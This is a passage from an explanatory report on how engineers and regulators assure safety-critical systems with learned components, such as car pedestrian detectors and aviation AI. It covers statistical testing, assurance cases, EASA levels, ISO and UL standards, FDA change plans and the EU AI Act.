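Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two general strategies. Engineers who take the dependability perspective place as little trust as possible in the learned component and verify the parts around it. Those who take the trustworthiness perspective try to justify trust in the component itself through careful training, testing and analysis.

The best argument for the dependability perspective is that the system's safety then does not depend on understanding a network with millions of parameters. Engineers have used much the same approach for commercial software they bought without knowing how its makers developed it. The evidence for a guard also remains valid when developers retrain the network, provided the guard itself is unchanged.

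The main objection is that a guard can enforce only rules that somebody can state, using facts that it can observe. A conventional program can calculate a stopping distance, but no simple program can determine whether a medical scan shows a tumour, which is why the hospital needs the learned component.

The trustworthiness perspective is most convincing for such tasks, because somebody has to measure and improve the component that makes the judgement. The National Academies conclude that current learned components do not meet safety-critical standards and that developers must redesign them to maintain verified accuracy throughout their operating domain. They also want components to report how uncertain they are. A car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead could then slow down until it gets a better view.

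This strategy also has serious weaknesses. The National Academies accept that no one can check some of its assumptions before use, such as whether the training data vary in all the ways that unfamiliar situations will. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the strategy's supporters often fail to assess realistically what harm could occur and how much confidence is needed, and that much of the research addresses robustness instead of accurate perception.

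Many real systems need a mixture, and engineers must then decide how much credit to give the learned component. Suppose a car is allowed to miss at most one person in 10,000. If engineers give its learned detector no credit, a radar guard has to meet this limit alone. If they credit the detector with missing at most one person in 100, the guard may miss up to one in 100 of the people the detector misses.

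The second arrangement may be no easier to test, because the guard's figure has to come from cases the detector misses. Engineers need about 300 of these cases. If the detector misses one encounter in 100, finding them takes 30,000 encounters, as many as testing the whole car. Dividing the requirement saves work only if engineers can deliberately create cases that defeat the detector, or have good reason to believe the radar works in those cases. One such reason might be that darkness affects a camera but not a radar.

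Bensalem and colleagues propose a two-step mixture. Engineers first analyse and test the whole system, and then examine the learned components in detail, because a study of a component alone can miss dangerous interactions with other parts. They don't expect the network alone to earn a strong guarantee, so they combine it with a monitor that rejects doubtful inputs. The guarantee they want has the form

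P(error rate ≤ ε) > 1 − δ.

With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, engineers would be more than 95% confident that at most one output in 1,000 is wrong.

Bensalem and colleagues' monitor would group past inputs into "boxes" according to the network's internal values, and estimate an error rate for each box. By the 3/p rule, showing with 95% confidence that a box's error rate is at most one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 error-free samples, or 3 million for 1,000 boxes. Because each limit has only 95% confidence, as many as 50 of the 1,000 could be expected to be wrong. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining these estimates into one guarantee to future work. They also note that a monitor that rejected every input would make the network safe but useless, so the guarantee has to come with a limit on rejections.

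Foundation models are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. For systems that contain them, Zheng and colleagues argue that engineers should focus proof effort on the parts and connections that matter for safety and have properties precise enough to check. They argue against trying to prove a foundation model correct as a whole, because it is too large, partly random and open-ended. The National Academies also consider it infeasible to scale existing verification methods to give meaningful guarantees for foundation models.

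If a foundation model replaced the car's detector, engineers could still prove properties of the ordinary code that turns the model's list of objects into a gap for the controller. The code should use the right units, treat an unknown object as a possible obstacle, and never interpret an empty list from a broken camera as a clear road. Violations of these properties are realistic faults, and such code is small enough to verify.

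Engineers may verify the parts of a system that are easy to check rather than the dangerous ones. Zheng and colleagues partly address this by requiring each proof to contribute to an argument about the whole system. But no proof about this code helps if the model leaves a pedestrian off the list, so engineers have to address that hazard with statistical tests, separate sensors or a narrower domain.

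### Four hazards of the example car

The following table shows one reasonable division of the work, assuming that the makers have limited the cruise control to motorways.

| Hazard | Property | Evidence before use | Check during use | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe command | From every permitted starting state, the controller keeps a safe gap | Proof about the closed loop; brake tests | Guard that brakes when the gap approaches the stopping distance | The measured gap is wrong, or the road is more slippery than assumed |
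| Missed pedestrian | The detector misses a person for too long in at most one encounter in 10,000 | Staged and simulated encounters, with results for each scenario | Radar guard; comparison between sensors | Some situations defeat both sensors, or the tests don't represent real encounters |
| Flickering detection | A person in mid-picture is reported again within three frames, and a new label never erases past positions | Tests on recordings with changed labels; proof about the tracking code | Monitor for lost objects and changing labels; the car assumes that the person is still there | The detector never reports the person at all, or the car brakes needlessly |
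| Conditions outside the domain | The system does not stay on beyond the motorway, in snow or above 100 km/h | Verification of the speed and map rules; tests of snow recognition | Speed, position and weather checks, followed by a handover | The map is out of date, the car fails to recognise snow, or the driver responds too slowly |

The evidence about the controller is the strongest and costs the least. The evidence about missed pedestrians is much weaker, although the possible harm is at least as great. Once the controller's proof is complete, the makers would probably do more good by spending further money on a better radar guard or more staged encounters than on a second proof of the controller.

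Flickering needs its own row because a detector can have good average accuracy and still keep losing the same person. Conventional tracking code, which engineers can verify before use, provides most of the remedy. All the other rows depend on the last one, because their evidence applies only within the permitted conditions.

### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

An assurance case connects this evidence to a claim about the whole car, for example that it causes at most one serious crash in 10 million hours when used as intended. Engineers divide this claim into smaller ones, such as a maximum crash rate for each hazard, and keep dividing until evidence can support each claim directly. They also need to support the claim that the list of hazards is complete enough, and for this they rely mainly on expert judgement and experience.

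Salay and colleagues follow Rushby's suggestion that whenever a claim is divided into smaller ones, the division should be logically valid, so that uncertainty enters only where evidence supports the smallest claims. If dangerous encounters occur at most once in 10,000 hours and the detector misses at most one person in 10,000, then it misses a person in a dangerous encounter at most once in 100 million hours. The multiplication is not in doubt, so reviewers can concentrate on whether the two figures are right.

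Dong and colleagues combine HAZOP with fault trees, diagrams that show which combinations of component failures lead to an accident. If any one of four hazards can cause a crash, their rates add up, so a limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for each hazard gives a total equal to the car's limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a crash requires both the detector and the guard to fail, its rate also depends on how closely their failures are linked.

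Doubts about separate claims add up, so if engineers are 95% confident in each of four claims, their confidence that all four are true could be as low as 80%. To be at least 95% confident that all four are true, they need 98.75% confidence in each. If a claim says that the failure probability is below p and rests on failure-free tests, this raises the number of tests it needs from about 3/p to 4.4/p, an increase of almost half.

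Reviewers also look for defeaters, which are reasons part of the argument could be wrong. For example, they might find that no test recording contains low sun, which could blind the camera and disrupt the weather check at the same time. The engineers would then have to collect new evidence, change the car or weaken the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby want the critical claims in a case to be supported well enough that no defeaters remain.

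*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned part of a system that brakes for pedestrians on country roads. Radar detects an object, a neural network uses the camera image to classify it as a pedestrian or not, and a monitor rejects images unlike the training images. The case contains 34 documents and other items, including the requirements, data, test results and a log of errors. Separate arguments cover the scope of the case, the requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the integration into the car.

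The developers also had to limit "ghost" braking, in which the system brakes because it mistakes something like an animal or a traffic cone for a pedestrian. They restricted the domain heavily and tested the system only in a simulator, and they warn that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle.

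## What regulators and standards ask for

An assurance case for a real product also has to convince people outside the company that wrote it. In most safety-critical fields, a regulator decides what developers must show before a system enters service and what they must monitor afterwards. Standards bodies, whose members come largely from industry, add the technical detail. Many of the rules for learned components are still drafts.

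| Sector | What developers must show before service | What they must watch afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (EU proposals) | Sound training data, adequate performance across the declared conditions, and a workable human role | Performance indicators, recorded data and documented updates |
| Driverless cars (EU) | Enough for the authorities to approve the type of vehicle | Safety-relevant events, which they report to the authorities |
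| Cars (US) | Nothing to a regulator in advance, because makers certify their own cars | Crashes and defects, which can lead to investigations and recalls |
| Medical devices (US) | Safety and effectiveness for the intended use, if the device needs review | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions |
| Nuclear plants (US) | A safety case based on physics rather than on learned models | Safety-relevant events at the plant |
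| High-risk AI (EU) | An "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness | Performance over the system's lifetime, and serious incidents |

### Authority and severity in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has worked out unusually detailed requirements for learned components. It classifies systems partly by how much authority they have. EASA (2026) described four levels to a conference of aviation authorities, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists their subdivisions. The examples in the table are only illustrations.

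| Level | Who decides and acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI processes information in the background, with no link to a decision | Filtering engine data |
| 1A | The AI assists a person, who decides | Marking the runway in a camera picture |
| 1B | The AI helps a person choose what to do | Recommending a cruising altitude |
| 2A | The AI acts by itself in support of a person who oversees it | Steering along a taxiway while the pilot watches |
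| 2B | The AI and a person work on a shared task, still under human oversight | Handling an engine failure together |
| 3A | The AI decides and acts, but a person can override it | A cargo drone with a remote supervisor |
| 3B | The AI decides and acts, and nobody can override it | The same drone without a supervisor |

The example cruise control would be at Level 2A.

EASA also considers how much harm a failure could do. Aviation engineers express this as a development assurance level, from A (a failure could destroy the aircraft) to E (no effect on safety). Levels closer to A require more rigorous development. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that EASA will at first accept no learned components at level A or B. Developers also cannot claim a lower level just because the learned component is a small part of a larger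 system.

This limit makes sense given what testing can support. Level A roles come under the airliner target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, while a "major" failure, which corresponds to level C, may occur about once per 100,000 hours. By the 3/p rule, supporting the level C figure takes 300,000 hours without a failure, which 300 simulated copies could complete in six weeks. The assurance level does not assign a failure rate to software, but the limit keeps learned components out of roles for which tests alone could never provide enough evidence.

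The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. According to Halldale, it opposes giving AI systems even limited authority in safety-critical work and wants people to remain the only decision-makers, which would rule out Level 2 and above for such tasks. EASA replies in part that a human "in the loop" is not enough, and it tells authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic. The Uber crash, in which the operator was inattentive, supports this point. Keeping the final decision with a pilot adds little safety if the pilot has two seconds to judge a recommendation and no independent information.

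### Learning assurance

For conventional software, engineers trace the code back to written requirements and measure how much of it their tests have run. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that measuring coverage is useless for a neural network because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

EASA's replacement is learning assurance. It consists of planned work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained component meets its requirements, generalises to new inputs and is robust. Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for the data and the training, which makes a W. For the car's detector, the process would go roughly like this:

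1. Define the conditions for the whole system, then the detector's own conditions in finer detail.
2. Write requirements for the detector, including how often it may be wrong.
3. Collect and label the data, check them for gaps, and keep the training and test sets separate.
4. Train the network offline, then measure its performance on the test set.
5. Convert the network for the car's computer, and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
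6. Test the detector on that computer, and then as part of the car.

EASA defines an operational design domain for the learned component and an operational domain for the whole system. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of EASA's latest concept paper, describes the two domains as a substitute for tracing code. Engineers cannot trace a network's output to a written rule, but they can check whether the input was within the declared conditions. Werner and colleagues developed their method for deriving one domain from the other partly because EASA gives little guidance on doing so.

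EASA also wants evidence that the data and tests leave no dangerous gaps in the domain. One approach it suggests is to divide the domain into hypercubes, which are boxes with one dimension for each condition, and check each box. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) identifies the number of dimensions as the main obstacle. The cruise controller has three inputs, so ten ranges for each make only 1,000 boxes, which engineers can easily test. If the detector's domain has ten conditions, such as brightness, rain and the angle of the sun, ten ranges for each make 10 billion boxes. One picture per box would take more than ten years of continuous video at 30 frames a second, and one picture provides very little evidence about a box.

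Another objective is a "quantifiable" bound on generalisation, meaning a limit on how much worse the component may perform on new inputs. One standard bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. With 95% confidence, for n independent test images drawn from actual use,

true error rate ≤ test error rate + √(ln 20 / 2n).

For 10,000 images, the added term is 1.2 percentage points. If a detector made no errors on these images, its developers could claim an error rate of at most 1.2%. The 3/p rule gives 0.03% for the same result. Both calculations are correct, but Hoeffding's inequality is loose when errors are rare. A requirement to state a bound therefore allows claims that differ 40-fold on the same evidence, so an authority has to look at how the developers calculated the bound.

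*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that statistical tests alone cannot meet EASA's objectives, and turns to formal verification, as with the ACAS Xu networks. Formal verification works for the cruise controller but not for the detector, which has no specification.

### What aviation developers must do after approval

EASA's proposal does not permit a safety-related system to keep learning while it operates. Developers can retrain it offline and introduce the new version through a documented change process. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that a change to the onboard computer or the development tools also requires an analysis of which evidence is still valid. This is sensible because rounding can make the same network give different answers on different hardware.

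The concept papers also require systems to record data so that people can monitor whether the system is used safely, the developer can keep reassessing its safety, and investigators can examine accidents. Investigators could explain the Uber crash because the car had recorded each classification and predicted path. A recording of only the final braking command would serve none of these purposes well.

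EASA told Halldale that organisations will have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. Its questions for authorities also cover data drift, a gradual change in the inputs that a system receives. For the car's detector, this could be a rise in the number of electric scooters. Drift is easier to detect than its effect on accuracy. Counting the scooters in the pictures shows that traffic has changed, but somebody has to label a sample of those pictures to find out whether the detector recognises the scooter riders.

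### Where the European proposals stand

EASA published its first proposed rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It wrote them in response to the EU's AI Act and expects them to maintain the current level of safety. They set general requirements for Levels 1 and 2. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). EASA plans a second proposal to apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. It says it may have to change several sets of rules, including those on aircrew, air traffic controllers and aerodromes.

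EASA sets out its technical thinking in a series of non-binding concept papers. The second issue, from March 2024, covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2, and EASA cautions that its guidance is neither definitive nor detailed. The proposed third issue, published on 3 June 2026, adds Level 3, reinforcement learning, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicit facts and rules. EASA (2026) accepted comments on it until 12 August.

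Reinforcement learning does not fit easily into a process built around data sets. A controller that learns by trial and error creates its own training data, and its developers usually have no labelled set of correct actions to test it against. They also have to justify the simulator and the reward, because a mistake in either can lead the controller to learn dangerous behaviour.

According to mefby's summary, the draft offers two ways to catch problems at Level 3, when nobody is watching the system. A person can supervise remotely and intervene when the system raises an alert, or an independent oversight system can replace the supervisor. The first option depends on the alerts, and the monitors described earlier miss many errors. The second is a guard, which engineers can verify only if it does not need machine learning to detect what is happening.

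Under the "net safety benefit" described in the same summary, EASA could lower a system's assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. The argument is that a strict rule can lead to deaths if it keeps a helpful system out of service. But the evidence for the benefit has to exist before the system enters service. Developers could collect some in "shadow operations", in which the system runs alongside the crew without controlling anything. This is good evidence for a system that gives advice, but for one that steers it has the same weakness as replaying old recordings.

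Authorities are applying the guidance to individual projects before any rules are in force. For example, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's special condition *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* refers to EASA's first concept paper. Progress at the higher levels may be slow. Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at Level 3B before 2050.

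### A joint standard, and a different approach in the United States

Manufacturers want one process that regulators on both sides of the Atlantic accept. The American standards body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been writing one, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019. The draft they presented in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers only networks that learn from labelled examples (supervised learning) and stay fixed after training. Engineers may use it only if their hazard analysis calls for level C or lower. It leaves out information security and human factors.

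Agreement on the standard has taken time. The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in mid-2027. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worried that the standard might arrive too late for its rulemaking.

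The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual applications before it writes general rules. For example, Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes, replacing an algorithm that needs far more computation. Collins and the FAA chose this function because it only gives advice and is at level D. They agreed on the evidence Collins would provide, including a description of the network's conditions, data and test results. This case is unusually easy because engineers can presumably check the network's answer against the original algorithm's for any input. Nothing can supply the right answer for every camera picture.

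The FAA's more basic concern is that the joint standard emphasises the development process over the finished network. The FAA wants developers to set requirements for properties of the network itself, such as expected error, sensitivity to small input changes and behaviour outside its domain, and then show that the deployed system meets them. This seems right for claims about failure rates, since two teams can follow the same careful process and produce detectors of very different quality. Evidence about the process is still needed for questions that tests of the network cannot settle, such as whether the test pictures were independent of the training pictures.

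### Four documents for one car

Carmakers have several standards that divide the work by the cause of the danger.

| Document | What it deals with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions, such as broken parts and software bugs | The camera freezes and keeps sending its last picture |
| ISO 21448 | Designs that work as intended but not well enough, and foreseeable misuse | The detector misses a person with an umbrella at dusk |
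| ISO/PAS 8800 | The learned component and its data | The training set contains hardly any umbrellas |
| UL 4600 | The safety argument for the whole vehicle | The fleet passes pedestrians more closely than the argument assumes |

ISO 26262 rates each hazard by the severity of the harm, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how well the driver can control it. Ratings run from A to D, with D the strictest, unlike in aviation. If a malfunction made the car drive on towards a person, the harm would be in the highest class, and so would the difficulty of control if most drivers could not react in time. In the earlier example, we assumed one such encounter in 100 hours on main roads, or about three a year for someone who drives 300 hours, which gives a rating of B. On motorways, with one encounter in 10,000 hours, the rating falls to A, so limiting the operating conditions also reduces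 the work that the standard requires.

The standard suggests a limit of 10⁻⁸ dangerous hardware failures an hour for the strictest rating. It has no such figure for software errors, and the detector's misses are usually not malfunctions.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers those misses. It sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The person with the umbrella starts out as an unknown hazard. Once a tester discovers it, it is a known hazard, and after retraining or a restriction on use it may become a known safe situation. Developers have to reduce both known and unknown hazards until the remaining risk is acceptable. They cannot count the unknown ones, so they have to estimate from testing how often the car still encounters a hazard they did not know about.

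ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends the other two ISO documents to learned components. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) still classes it as an emerging standard for AI in autonomous systems.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a complete safety case and indicators that show whether the case's claims still hold in service. It lets developers choose the design, the test methods and the pass mark. It mainly covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so the example cruise control is outside its core scope, though the makers could borrow its approach.

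None of these standards is a law. In the United States, carmakers declare that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the regulator intervenes afterwards, as it did with Waymo and the school buses. In the EU, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before sale. The EU's 2022 rules for driverless vehicles are among the few to include a figure for overall safety, an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, though manufacturers can use another measure if they can justify it. Testing alone can hardly show that a vehicle meets such a low limit, so manufacturers have to combine tests with other arguments.

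### Agreeing on updates in advance

Medical-device makers have a way to update a learned component without a new review each time. In December 2022, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The FDA's guidance divides the plan into three parts:

- a description of the planned changes, such as retraining on pictures from new scanners
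- a protocol for making and testing them, with criteria that each new version must meet
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, including how several changes might interact

The developers can then release any version that stays within the plan. A significant change outside it, such as using a lung-scan program to diagnose heart disease, needs a new application.

The plan's safety depends heavily on its test protocol. Suppose the protocol requires each new version to find all of 59 tumours in scans from new patients. A version that misses 5% of tumours passes about 5% of the time. If the developers train 20 such versions, test each on a fresh set of patients and release the first that passes, there is about a 63% chance that at least one passes. Reusing the same patients creates another problem, because developers gradually fit the program to those scans. A good protocol therefore has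 to limit the number of attempts and protect the test data as well as set a pass mark.

This arrangement would also suit the car's detector, because its makers will want to retrain it often. They could specify in advance that a new version must have no new long misses in 300,000 replayed encounters. The arrangement would suit the controller less well, because replayed recordings cannot fully test it.

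### Nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators allow learned components the smallest role. Grosvenor and colleagues report that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in a 2024 assessment, expects physics-based models in roles that are significant for safety. The assessment lists problems with learned models, including unusual inputs, opaque reasoning and the lack of correct answers to test against. The commission nevertheless anticipates autonomous operation in its proposed 2026 rule for microreactors (very small nuclear plants). Grosvenor and colleagues have an interest in reading the commission as favoring physics-based models, because their company builds systems in which validated physics takes precedence. They acknowledge that the documents they compare across nuclear power, aviation and space do not form a single certification regime.

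A learned component could look for early signs of wear in a pump while a conventional system remains responsible for shutting down the reactor. But even a learned component without a safety role can affect safety if it makes shutdowns necessary more often. Suppose the shutdown system fails on one demand in 1,000. If the plant needs it once a year, it fails about once in 1,000 years. If a learned controller upsets the plant ten times a year, and each upset requires a shutdown, the same shutdown system fails about once in 100 years.

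### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which applies across sectors, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifetime. In the instructions for use, providers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it. The system must keep logs automatically. After release, providers must follow a plan for collecting and analysing performance data, and must report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days of learning of them.

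These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. According to the technology firm IntuitionLabs, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus moves the dates to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as choosing job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

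The Act affects cars and aircraft indirectly. The EU must take the Act's technical requirements into account when writing vehicle and aviation rules, which is why EASA refers to it. These requirements include accuracy, robustness and logging but not the Act's chapter on monitoring after release, so monitoring duties have to come from each sector's own rules.

The Act also allows a high-risk system to keep learning in service, which EASA's proposal forbids. Changes that the provider specified at the original assessment do not require a new assessment. This is similar to the FDA's change plans. EASA's stricter proposal is less flexible, but it would mean that every version used in flight has been tested.

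### What the rules leave open

Few of these documents explain how to prove that a learned component is good enough or set a numerical threshold for "good enough", and research has not yet produced a standard method to adopt. Tambon and colleagues reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 on certifying systems that use machine learning. They found great interest in the subject but little variety in the data sets and models, and weak links between universities and industry. Researchers also mostly studied robustness, uncertainty, explainability and verification separately, although a certificate would have to draw on all of them. A more recent review, cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, found that no single certification method is sufficient at every level of criticality.

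Regulators and standards bodies have good reason not to prescribe a verification method. Verifying the ACAS Xu networks could take days in 2017 and now takes minutes at most, so a rule that required the 2017 technique would already be out of date. Leaving thresholds open is harder to justify. ISO 21448 lets manufacturers set their own targets, so two carmakers could tolerate quite different rates of missed pedestrians and both follow the standard. Buyers could not compare the cars unless the makers published those rates.

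Open rules also leave more of the work to the reviewer. An authority that receives a claimed error rate has to judge the data, statistics and assumptions behind it, often with fewer specialists than the applicant has. EASA advises authorities to work out early what expertise, documents and test evidence they need, what they can review themselves, and what needs an independent assessor.
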